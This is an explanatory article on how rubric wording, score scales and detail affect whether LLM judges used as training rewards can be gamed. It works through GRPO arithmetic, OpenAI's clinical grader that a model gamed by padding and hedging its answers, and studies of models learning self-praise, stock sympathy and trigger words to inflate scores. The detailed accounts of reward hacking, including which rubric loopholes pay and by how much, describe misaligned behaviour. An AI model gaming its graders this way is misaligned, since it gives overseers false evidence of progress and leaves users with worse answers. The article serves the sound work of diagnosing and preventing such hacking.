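# How a rubric's wording, score scale and level of detail affect whether an AI judge can be gamed

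## How a written rubric becomes a training reward

Reinforcement fine-tuning is further training in which a language model learns from scores on its own answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to higher scores. A short program can grade answers that are simply right or wrong, as in arithmetic, but it cannot tell whether a reply to an unhappy customer is good. For tasks like that, developers use a second language model, the judge, and give it a rubric, which is a set of written instructions for scoring an answer. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have all sold this as a service in which the customer supplies prompts and a rubric and receives a trained model.

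Training pushes up the score, which is only a stand-in for what the customer wants. Sometimes the model raises its score without giving better answers, or while giving worse ones, which researchers call reward hacking. The judge's own quirks often cause this, but the wording of the rubric, which the customer writes, can also make the judge easier or harder to fool.

### One training step

Suppose a shop wants a model that answers its support mail. One prompt in its dataset is from a customer who wants a refund for a new kettle that arrived cracked. The model being trained (the "policy" in research papers) writes eight replies, which differ because it picks words with some randomness. For each reply, the judge receives the rubric, the customer's message, the shop's returns policy and the reply itself, and returns a numerical score. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly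 to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable, and moves on to the next prompt. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes the same cycle of sampling, grading and updating, which runs until the data are used up or the developer stops at a checkpoint.

The update to the trained model uses only the judge's numerical score. In OpenAI's *Graders* documentation, the judge returns a list of reasoning steps along with the score. The service then trims the score to the permitted range and turns any non-numeric output into 0. The reasoning steps may help the judge or a person reading the logs. The trained model doesn't need to see the rubric either, because it learns which responses score well by trying different ones.

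### The parts of a rubric

The shop's rubric might begin, "Score the reply against the returns policy. Score each line separately." The rest of the rubric fits in a small table.

| Criterion | Weight | Score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy | 0.5 | 1: offers the refund that the policy grants. 0: anything else. |
| Timing | 0.3 | 1: says when the money will arrive. 0: does not. |
| Tone | 0.2 | 1: polite, and responds to this customer's problem. 0.5: polite but generic. 0: rude, or blames the customer. |

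Each row is a criterion, a requirement that the judge scores separately. The scale is the set of scores the judge can give, here two levels for remedy and timing and three for tone. The descriptions beside the numbers are score anchors, which define what each score means. The weights set how much each criterion counts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) expresses the reward as a weighted sum, in which each criterion's score is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. A reply that offers the right refund, gives no date and is polite in a generic way earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.6.

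Many rubrics are looser than this. Some ask for a holistic score, one number for the whole answer with no separate criteria. OpenAI's guide combines two graders in an example where a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. A simple text match checks the verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and counts for half the score. The other half comes from a judge that scores the explanation on five anchored levels from 0 to 1, guided by sample answers and their scores. Even a careful rubric like this has flaws. The anchor for 0.75 covers answers with "slight rewording that does not change meaning", so a judge that applied it literally would mark down a correct answer for using its own words, yet one of the sample answers is also reworded and gets full marks.

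### Quality, bias and noise

A judge's score mixes together three things, and Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as their sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is how well the answer does what the customer wanted. Bias is credit for some feature, such as length or self-praise, regardless of the answer's quality. Noise is the rest of the score, which varies for reasons unrelated to the answer, so the same answer might get 0.6 on one run and 0.7 on the next. Reward hacking is when average bias rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls.

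The bias term has two sources that are easy to confuse. A judge can misapply a sound rubric, or it can correctly apply a rubric that omits something the customer cares about. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) insist on separating the two because a better judge fixes only the first.

### Eight replies under GRPO

Bias and noise of the same size can have very different effects on training, and the arithmetic of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) shows why. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced this algorithm in 2024, and most of the open experiments on rubric rewards use it or a close variant. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean score from the answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Training makes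 answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the eight kettle replies are equally good, each worth the 0.6 computed above, but four of them also include a paragraph of stock sympathy that would suit any complaint. Under the tone anchor, those four are still generic and should get 0.5 for tone, but the judge gives them 1 because of the padding. Tone has a weight of 0.2, so this raises their total scores by 0.1, to 0.7. Every score is now 0.05 from the group mean of 0.65, so the standard deviation is 0.05. The padded replies get an advantage of (0.70 − 0.65) / 0.05 = +1, and the plain replies get −1.

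(The exact figure depends on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing the squared differences by seven instead of eight gives about +0.94 and −0.94.)

If nothing else separates the replies, the size of the bonus doesn't affect the advantages. A judge that gave padded replies only 0.01 extra would still produce +1 and −1, because dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales any spread in the scores to the same size. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, in general, the less the scores in a group vary, the larger the advantages become. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so a small bias stays small.

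Honest improvement gets no more reward than padding. If two of the plain replies had mentioned the cracked kettle and fairly earned the full tone mark, six replies would score 0.7 and two would score 0.6. The two honest replies and the four padded ones would all get an advantage of about +0.58. GRPO assigns a reply's advantage to every token in it, so the filler gets the same advantage as the sentence that grants the refund.

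If training continues long enough, every reply will contain the padding. All eight replies then score 0.7, so every advantage is zero and the judge's scores provide no signal to remove the padding. The average reward has risen from 0.65 to 0.70 without any benefit to customers.

If the extra 0.1 instead goes to four replies at random, those four still get +1 within this group. But a padded reply is as likely to miss the extra 0.1 as to receive it, so over hundreds of prompts the updates that encourage padding and those that discourage it roughly cancel. The noise does obscure real differences between replies, so the model needs more samples to learn the same thing.

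Hosted services don't necessarily use GRPO. OpenAI describes its method only as "policy-gradient updates", a broad family that includes GRPO. Amazon Web Services' *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* names GRPO. Any method that rewards high scores will favour a feature that reliably raises them, but it amplifies small bonuses only if it divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.

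### What happens when the bias is real

Wang and colleagues tested the amplification directly. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO against a rubric judge, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected one chosen feature: particular words, a particular layout, blessing phrases or self-praise. They logged the original score separately from the total reward. In six of eight runs, the total reward kept rising while the original score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to earn the bonus.

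The model took between 68 and 478 steps to begin hacking. It was quickest with features that already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary learning was already making those more common. It was slowest with self-praise, which was associated with worse answers early in training. The order was the same when the bonus was changed to 0.3 or 1.0. Hacking also hurt performance outside the training reward. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics, the starting model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, but training with a self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. These results come from one small model and an artificial, unusually consistent bias. A real judge's preferences are less consistent and probably harder to find.

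The effect on training depends a good deal on what kind of errors the grader makes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimals and altered the grader in different ways. Moderate random errors delayed learning but left the final result much the same. The researchers then made the grader accept any output that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did mostly correct sums. When it was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", against 85.6% with a correct grader. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time. The share of wrong answers that the grader accepted at the start was a poor predictor of these results, and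 training could collapse even when that share was very low.

The claim that noise mostly slows learning also has limits. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which another Qwen model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the grader's verdicts were reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the verdicts were correct. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed. Training also usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that when this penalty is held fixed, training on a signal weakened by noise ends with a worse model, so training for longer may not make up the loss. Most of these results come from right-or-wrong grading of mathematics and code. They help explain how noise affects training on graded rubric scores, but the percentages can't be assumed to apply there.

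### Undeserved credit, refused credit and exploitability

In a rubric with separate criteria, a false positive occurs when the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet, such as by giving full marks for tone to stock sympathy. A false negative occurs when the judge refuses credit for a criterion that the answer does meet. The false positive rate is the share of unmet criteria that the judge credits, and the false negative rate is the share of met criteria that it rejects.

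If a judge's errors are random, its rates of wrongly crediting and wrongly rejecting answers together determine how much training signal is left. Suppose it credits 20% of the answers that fail a criterion and rejects 10% of those that meet it. Answers that meet the criterion then average 0.9 on it, and answers that fail it average 0.2. The gap is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect judge, and comparing answers within a group removes the 0.2 baseline they share. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that under GRPO, learning slows as this gap shrinks, stops when it reaches zero, and favors answers that fail the criterion when it is negative.

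Even then, false positives can do more harm than false negatives. In Gupta and Joshi's code-writing experiments, where the gap was 0.3 in both cases, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. With correct grading, it was 20.8. False negatives that follow a pattern can also lead the model to develop odd habits. When Egashira and colleagues had their grader reject correct answers written in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

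Exploitability is how far a model can raise its score under a given rubric and judge without giving better answers. Wang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for how fast a hack spreads after the model finds it. The judge's error rate before training is a poor measure of exploitability, because training changes the answers that the judge has to score. In one of Egashira and colleagues' set-ups, the grader accepted near misses, and within about 50 training steps it was accepting almost every wrong answer.

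Reward curves can't reliably show whether a model is gaming the judge. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide treats a widening gap between reward on the training prompts and reward on held-out prompts as a sign of hacking. That can catch a trick tied to the training prompts, but the same judge scores both sets, so stock sympathy would raise both rewards without widening the gap. OpenAI suggests comparing the judge's scores with those of human experts, which is slower but directly tests whether the judge's scores are accurate.

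### Where customers can do this

According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, customers on Amazon Bedrock pick a judge model, write its instructions and set the criteria and scoring guidelines. AWS lists Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B as the models that can be trained this way. Microsoft Foundry offers this training for OpenAI's o4-mini, and in May 2026 Microsoft moved GPT-5 from private preview to general availability with restricted access.

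OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026, and since 2 July existing customers can start a job only if they have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no self-serve customer can create new fine-tuning jobs. Reinforcement fine-tuning may have ended sooner, because OpenAI's guide lists o4-mini as the only supported model, and its *Deprecations* page set that model's shutdown for 23 October 2026.

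## A clinical grader that was gamed and then rewritten

OpenAI's tutorial *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes training the reasoning model o4-mini to answer medical questions. The model gamed the judge, so OpenAI rewrote the rubric and trained again. The tutorial includes both rubrics in full, so readers can work out what the same answer earns under each.

### The task

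Each case describes a patient and asks a question, and the model must reply with a clinical term. Its prompt reads "respond with exactly one phrase: the single most likely outcome or phenomenon" and forbids explanations and commentary. OpenAI drew 100 cases for training and 100 for testing from a public dataset, and used the dataset's reference answers without verifying them.

According to *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024), which explains where the dataset came from, the cases are multiple-choice exam questions rewritten as open-ended problems. The tutorial instead describes them as real-world transcripts in which a physician sums up a patient. The difference matters for grading because an exam question has one keyed answer. A doctor treating a suspected heart attack may well give both aspirin and nitroglycerin, but if the key has "aspirin", a reply that lists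 both drugs hasn't chosen between them.

OpenAI first graded answers with a program instead of an AI judge. The program gave 85% of the score for fuzzy similarity between the answer and the reference, and 15% for an exact match. It didn't account for medical meaning, so "hypopituitarism" scored 0.48 against "pituitary adenoma", mostly because the two share letters. It also gave the full 85% to any answer that contained every word of the reference, whatever else the answer said. The reward stayed flat during training, and OpenAI replaced the program with an AI judge, GPT-4.1.

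### A rubric made of credits

The judge's first rubric was a list of credits and one deduction.

| What the judge finds | Credit |
|---|---|
| Exact lexical match | +0.15 |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| Same disease family | +0.35 |
| Partial term overlap | +0.15 |
| Completely unrelated | −0.10 |

The judge starts at 0, adds every credit that applies, and keeps the total between 0 and 1.

If the reference is "aspirin" and the model answers "aspirin", the exact match earns 0.15. Any further credit depends on how the judge interprets the other rows. The answer may earn another 0.15 for word overlap, but it is unclear whether a word counts as its own synonym, or whether aspirin, a drug, belongs to a disease family. A judge that awards all four credits gives 1.00, which is probably what OpenAI intended, since the credits add up to exactly that. A judge that treats "exact match" and "synonym"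 as alternatives could give a perfect answer as little as 0.15, less than half of what a synonym earns.

The credits also overlap. Two names for one disease always belong to the same disease family, so a synonym earns both credits for a single fact. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists redundant criteria, which score the same behaviour twice, as a rubric defect.

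The deduction has almost no effect. A completely unrelated answer starts at 0, drops to −0.10, and returns to 0 when the judge applies the floor. The deduction could only matter if an unrelated answer happened to share a word with the reference, in which case the score would fall from 0.15 to 0.05. The rubric has no penalty for saying too much.

OpenAI's template also passed the judge the reference answer and the model's answer without the patient's case or the instruction to give one phrase. The judge therefore couldn't tell when an answer broke that instruction.

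### Why padding paid

The scores soon jumped, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points. OpenAI found that the model had started padding its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. When the reference answer was "aspirin", the model wrote "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin" and then added more. When it was "continue unfractionated heparin", the model also recommended starting warfarin and explained how long to overlap the two drugs.

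OpenAI's explanation is that the long answers inflated "lexical_similarity". An item with that name appears in the replacement rubric, but not in the one the model gamed. The closest item in the gamed rubric is the credit for partial overlap, which is worth only 0.15, and a padded answer loses the 0.15 for an exact match. If the judge followed the rubric, word overlap alone could not raise a score by 20 points.

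Hedging explains the rise better. Suppose the model thinks there is a 60% chance that the key has "aspirin" and a 40% chance that it has "nitroglycerin". Suppose also that the judge:

- gives 1.00 for the exact answer
- gives 0.35 for the wrong one of these two drugs, counting them as the same family
- gives 0.85 for an answer that names both, which misses only the exact-match credit

Answering "aspirin" then scores 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.74 on average. Answering "aspirin plus nitroglycerin" scores 0.85 every time. The model would have to be more than 77% sure of aspirin for the single answer to score higher on average. The numbers are illustrative, but the incentive comes from how the rubric adds credits. Extra material can lower the score by at most 0.15, and it can gain any of the other credits.

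An incentive like this only matters if the model already pads its answers sometimes, because training can't reinforce something the model never does. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this by training a small model on mathematics against seven judges. In most of the 36 runs, they had first taught the model to produce various junk answers, such as a lone bracket, at different rates. For each kind of junk, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. Hacking took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone predicted which kind the model would exploit first in only six of them.

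Padding probably scores high on both counts. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) note in *SimpleQA Verified* that current models often give more information than a short factual question needs. Even before training, o4-mini answered "enveloped double stranded linear dna virus" where the reference answer did not mention "linear".

The same thing happens on a larger scale when a judge adds up a long checklist. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to give medical advice, with a reward that summed the credits for separate criteria. The model's score for covering the checklist rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one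 of which was not to bury the referral in text.

Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers and scored them again, which revealed the incentive to game the grader. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, a change no larger than a harmless paraphrase could cause.

Length was not the main problem. Training with a tighter length limit made the answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria reached only 27.1. It reached 34.9 when the researchers kept the criteria's wording but rewarded an answer only for groups in which it met every criterion. That is still far below the untrained model's score, and a language model, not doctors, applied the physicians' criteria. But the results suggest that adding up points for separate criteria causes a good part of the drop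 in score.

### The rewritten rubric

OpenAI replaced the credits with six levels, and the judge has to choose one.

| Level | What it describes | Clinical similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact concept or accepted synonym | 1.00 |
| 2 | Same concept, but a harmless modifier differs | 0.85 |
| 3 | Same disease or drug family, wrong subtype | 0.45 |
| 4 | Same organ system, different disease or treatment | 0.30 |
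| 5 | Only partial overlap in mechanism | 0.10 |
| 6 | Unrelated | 0.00 |

The judge then calculates

score = 0.9 × clinical similarity + 0.1 × word similarity − any penalty

Word similarity is based on edit distance, the number of single letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. Dividing this number by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The penalty of 0.05 applies when the answer lacks a word such as "acute" or "left" that the reference contains. Level 6 always scores 0. Seven worked examples follow. OpenAI drafted all this with help from another of its models, o3, using answers from the untrained model and from the model that had learned to pad.

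Choosing one level is an improvement, because an answer can no longer collect separate credits for being a synonym, belonging to the right family and sharing a word. The new rubric also gives at most 0.10 for matching words, while the old one gave up to 0.30. Later experiments test whether describing the levels of a scale helps in general.

### The aspirin answer under both rubrics

OpenAI quotes the padded answer as "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin", and this calculation assumes that it ended there. The answer has 47 characters and "aspirin" has 7, so reducing it to "aspirin" takes 40 deletions. The word similarity is therefore 1 − 40/47, or 0.149, which adds 0.015 to the score. No penalty applies, and the rest of the score depends on which level the judge chooses. For the additive rubric, the calculation also assumes that the judge gives the padded answer the synonym, family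 and overlap credits.

| Rubric and reading | "aspirin" | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, every fitting credit counts | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Additive, exact match counts alone | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Six-level, padded answer at level 1 | 1.00 | 0.915 |
| Six-level, padded answer at level 2 | 1.00 | 0.780 |
| Six-level, padded answer at level 3 | 1.00 | 0.420 |

The six-level rubric resolves the old ambiguity, and the plain answer now always scores higher than the padded one. The size of the penalty for padding is less clear. A judge might decide that the padded answer contains the exact concept and choose level 1. The padded answer then loses 0.085, which is less than the 0.15 it lost under the more generous reading of the old rubric. A judge that objects to the second drug has no obvious level to choose, because none of the descriptions covers a right answer with another answer attached.

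Edit distance can't reliably separate a long synonym from padding. For example, "acetylsalicylic acid", another name for aspirin, belongs at level 1. It has a word similarity of 0.2 and scores 0.920, almost the same as the padded answer at that level.

Hedging can still raise the score. If the judge puts the wrong drug at level 4, the model that is 60% sure of aspirin now scores 0.72 on average by answering "aspirin". "Aspirin plus nitroglycerin" scores 0.94 if the judge puts it at level 1, 0.80 at level 2 and 0.44 at level 3, so naming both drugs is worse only at level 3.

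### A missing rule against several answers

The new rubric never forbids multiple answers. OpenAI describes the rewrite as "enforcing stricter output constraints", but the constraints in the printed rubric concern the format of the judge's own output. None of the seven examples shows a padded answer, although padding was the reason for the rewrite and OpenAI had real cases it could have used. The judge still doesn't see the question or the one-phrase instruction.

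OpenAI already had a rule that would have helped. The grading prompt for its SimpleQA test, introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), tells the judge to accept an answer with extra content only if it includes the whole reference and nothing incorrect or contradictory. This rule can be hard to apply. Correct answers with added information were among those whose grades varied most when Haas and colleagues had the SimpleQA judge grade each answer ten times at a setting that makes its output more random. The rule would be even harder to apply in the clinical task, because a judge that isn't given the question often can't determine whether an extra drug is a mistake.

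In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), the judge fills in a form, and a program turns the entries into a score. An answer that offers several candidates starts at 0.25, even if one of them is right. To apply this rule, the judge only has to count the answers, which is easier than judging whether the extra ones are wrong. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, listing candidates raises a model's expected score only when its best guess is less than 25% likely to be right. A judge using the whole form graded factual answers more accurately than three ordinary judges, but the experiment did not test the rule about several candidates separately or use the form as a training reward.

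Such a rule works better as a cap than as a deduction. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a model can offset a deduction by adding material that earns credit. If the judge must give 0.25 or less to any answer with two candidates, nothing else in the answer can raise its score above 0.25.

Even a good rule may only push the model towards another weakness in the judge. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with one kind of junk answer blocked outright, as if someone had patched the judge. In all four, the model exploited another kind instead. They had deliberately made those other kinds common, so this result probably overstates the risk for an ordinary model.

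### Mistakes in the examples and rules

One worked example breaks a rule in the rubric. The reference is "acute pancreatitis" and the answer is "pancreatitis". OpenAI puts this at level 2 with a word similarity of 0.78 and calculates the score as 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.78 = 0.843. But the rubric deducts 0.05 for omitting any word on a list that includes "acute", so the score should be 0.793. The word similarity is also wrong. Deleting "acute" and the space removes 6 of 18 characters, which leaves a similarity of 0.67. With both corrections, the score is 0.782.

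A judge that learns from this example may stop applying the penalty or apply it inconsistently. The rubric also contradicts itself. Level 2 gives "acute" and "left" as examples of harmless modifiers, but both words appear on the penalty list as clinically critical. If the reference is "left optic nerve" and the model answers "right optic nerve", a judge following the text literally would choose level 2, subtract 0.05 and give the wrong eye 0.79, which is above the pass mark of 0.75 that OpenAI had set.

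Another example scores the answer "riboflavin deficiency" at 0.825 against the reference "riboflavin", on the grounds that both refer to the same vitamin. But riboflavin deficiency is the illness caused by lacking that vitamin. The answer is fine apart from the extra word if the question was which vitamin the patient lacks, but wrong if it was which substance a certain enzyme needs. The judge is given only the two phrases, so it can't determine which question was asked. This is also the only example in which the answer is the reference plus an extra word, and it teaches the judge to be lenient about additions.

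Other word similarities in the rubric are also wrong. It gives 0.82 for "valproate" and "valproic acid", but the formula gives 0.54. Word similarity has a weight of only 0.1, so this error changes the score by less than 0.03. Still, OpenAI's service could combine graders, so the judge could have chosen the level and left the letter counting and arithmetic to a program.

### What the results can't show

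After training with the six-level rubric, OpenAI ran the tuned model and two untuned models three times each on the 100 test cases.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned o4-mini | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 |
| Untuned o4-mini | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 |
| Untuned o3 | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 |

OpenAI calls this a boost of about 5 points in accuracy, but the figures are averages of partial credit, and the share of correct answers could have changed by more or less than that. The average would rise by about 0.05 if ten answers moved from the wrong subtype to the right disease, or if 37 nearly correct answers only fixed a harmless modifier.

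The three runs are three sets of answers from one tuned model, so they don't show how much the result would vary if OpenAI retrained the model. Every tuned run beat every untuned o4-mini run, but o3's score varied by 0.064 between runs on the same 100 cases, which is more than the gain from training.

The larger problem is that the outputs were scored with the six-level rubric and the same judge. If the tuned model had learned to exploit the riboflavin example or the missing rule on multiple answers, its higher score would have looked like progress. OpenAI also never published scores for the padding model under the new rubric, or for the new model under the old one. Without those scores, readers can't tell how much padding the rewrite removed.

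OpenAI admits that "some verbosity crept in despite mitigations". For a case whose reference was "acute rheumatic fever", the tuned model gave that diagnosis but also named the infection behind it and the type of immune reaction. The added text is an explanation, which the prompt forbids, rather than a second guess. At level 1, the 78 extra characters would lower the score by about 0.08.

OpenAI's analysis of the tuned model's mistakes seems to have used scores from the old string-matching program instead of the six-level rubric. The tutorial gives "carotid duplex ultrasound" a score of 0.5525 against "carotid doppler" and concludes that the grading is harsh on near misses. The old program produces exactly that score (0.85 × 0.65), while the rubric rounds to three decimals. The chart of scores has the same problem. Its counts can't average 0.72 if the scale starts at 0, and they put 39 of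 the tuned model's answers in the top two of ten bands, against 46 for the untuned model. The chart more likely shows that the tuned model's wording had moved slightly further from the references, though OpenAI reads it as a sign of stronger medical reasoning.

Even if the gain is real, the rubric's wording may not be the cause. The levels, weights, penalty and examples all changed at once, so it's unclear which of them helped. The tuned model also used an average of 1,820 reasoning tokens per answer, compared with 424 before training. OpenAI didn't test whether untuned o4-mini would have gained as much with more reasoning tokens.

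No doctor checked the scores. OpenAI used o3 to spot-check the judge and wrote that expert review is essential for real use. It also noticed that o3 and the tuned model sometimes scored zero on the same cases, and suspected that some reference answers were wrong. The scores therefore don't show how often the judge gives undeserved credit, or denies credit to a good answer, under either rubric. Measuring this would require expert grades for the same answers under both rubrics, and a later section describes this kind of test.

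## Vague instructions and the surface cues they let in

OpenAI's clinical rubric had gaps, but it specified what the judge should compare. Many judges get much less specific instructions. The shop with the cracked kettle could replace its table of criteria with one line, "Rate the quality of this reply from 0 to 1", and the judge would still return a number for every reply.

A judge asked only to score the "quality" of a shop's reply about a refund has to supply its own standard. It might care most about whether the refund is right, or about how warm the reply sounds, and the shop sees only the score. Even long rubrics leave some of this to the judge, though far less than "quality" does. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that OpenAI wrote to detect political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which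 people from different political traditions understand differently, so the judge has to pick one meaning.

### Length and other surface cues

A judge's own standard can include surface cues, features such as length, tone or formatting that can raise a score without making the answer better. Researchers have studied length the most, and their results conflict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) had judges compare answers with expanded versions of them. Llama and two Gemini models favoured the longer version (by 0.24 to 0.44 on the paper's scale), Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (by 0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions, with the largest value being 0.010 for GPT-4o-mini. But that test used a single rubric, and the paper warns against assuming that the result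 holds for others.

Surface cues are hard to isolate because they often accompany real quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used models given only the surface form of two answers to predict the verdicts in five public datasets. The predictions matched 55% to 67% of the verdicts, including about two-thirds of the human votes on MT-Bench. Those voters may have preferred long answers for their length or because they covered more.

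Chen and colleagues also tested how seven judges responded to small edits. The judges rarely changed their verdicts when an edit changed only the style, but they often failed to react when it changed the meaning. They tended to notice when a claim became broader, but mostly missed it when a claim became more certain. A judge can therefore be consistent and still overlook a real difference between answers.

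### Exam grading with and without a rubric

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how removing the rubric affects AI judges' grading. Two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort each, which gave six answer sheets. Lin added a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded every sheet three times, for 3,456 grades in all. With the full rubrics, differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for only 0.2%.

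Lin then had the judges regrade answers to 12 of the questions with less guidance. In one version, they had the official answer but not the criteria or the descriptions of the score levels. In the other, they saw only the question and the answer to grade. The table gives agreement as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges, so a value of 1 would mean the judges were interchangeable.

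| Guidance | Agreement | Change in average score | Spread between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| None | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

Scores run from 0 to 1. The last column shows how far apart the judges placed the six models' answers, relative to the full rubric. Each value is the median across the five questions where those answers clearly differed.

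Removing the criteria and levels changed almost nothing. Removing the official answer as well made the judges agree less and mark more generously. They also got worse at recognising a correct answer, and the score for the sheet of official answers dropped to 0.957.

A judge doesn't need the official answer if it can solve the question itself. On the mathematics question and one of the civics questions, the judges separated the answers as well as before. On questions they couldn't check without the official answer, the spread fell to 30–36% of its earlier value. Reasoning effort also began to matter. Without any guidance, Luna's grades were 0.143 away from the full-rubric consensus at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

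Criteria may still be useful. Three of the 12 questions were writing tasks with no official answer, so they couldn't be used to test whether criteria can replace an answer key. The judges gave all six models nearly the same mark for their essays whatever guidance they were given, even a 26-level rubric. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, and Lin had no human markers to check which. Support mail is closer to these essays than to a geography question, because many different replies could be good.

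The experiment also doesn't show what the judges relied on once the key was gone. Lin found no sign that judges with the full rubrics rewarded length. Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored almost the same on average, 0.875 against 0.868. Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher, but probably because they met more of the rubric's criteria. Lin didn't repeat this check without the rubrics, so the extra 0.074 could come from surface cues or from wrong answers that the judges couldn't recognise as wrong.

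Lin also reports that the judges' agreement was only 0.466 on six other questions for which the exam boards had published no scoring criteria, compared with at least 0.94 on the rest. Agreement fell because the judges gave every answer nearly the same mark, which left few differences between answers for them to agree on. Their marks for the same answer were no further apart than usual.

Bunched scores like these could be a problem in training because GRPO rescales whatever differences remain. If a judge scores the answers almost the same on substance, a slight preference for a friendly closing could decide which ones training reinforces.

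More detailed instructions may not fix this. In tests on chat replies, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions made scores steadier across different wordings of the prompt but barely improved the judges' ability to tell answers apart.

### How a model finds a cue and spreads it

No model was learning from Lin's judges, so the answers never changed to suit them. Wang and colleagues studied what happens when answers do change, using the experiment with artificial bonuses described earlier, which they call CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). They tested each of their four cues on both HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of writing instructions. The word cue was "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing such as "feel free to ask" on HealthBench. The tone cue was a blessing or a warm sign-off, the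 self-praise cue was a remark that the answer met the user's needs, and the format cue was a rigid three-part layout.

The researchers counted hacking as starting at the first step where the bonus noticeably raised the average reward and the cue was common among the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Task | Cue | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
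|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | none | – | – |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | – | – |

On IFBench, the instruction-following benchmark used for the VerInstruct runs, the untrained model scored 31.7, and training without a bonus raised that to 33.3. All three hacked models scored below the untrained one. On HealthBench, training without a bonus raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, and the word and tone runs still finished slightly above the untrained model. Self-praise lowered scores the most on both benchmarks, even though it appeared last.

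A general benchmark could miss this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to varied prompts, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the habits learned through reward hacking also raise scores from the benchmark's judge.

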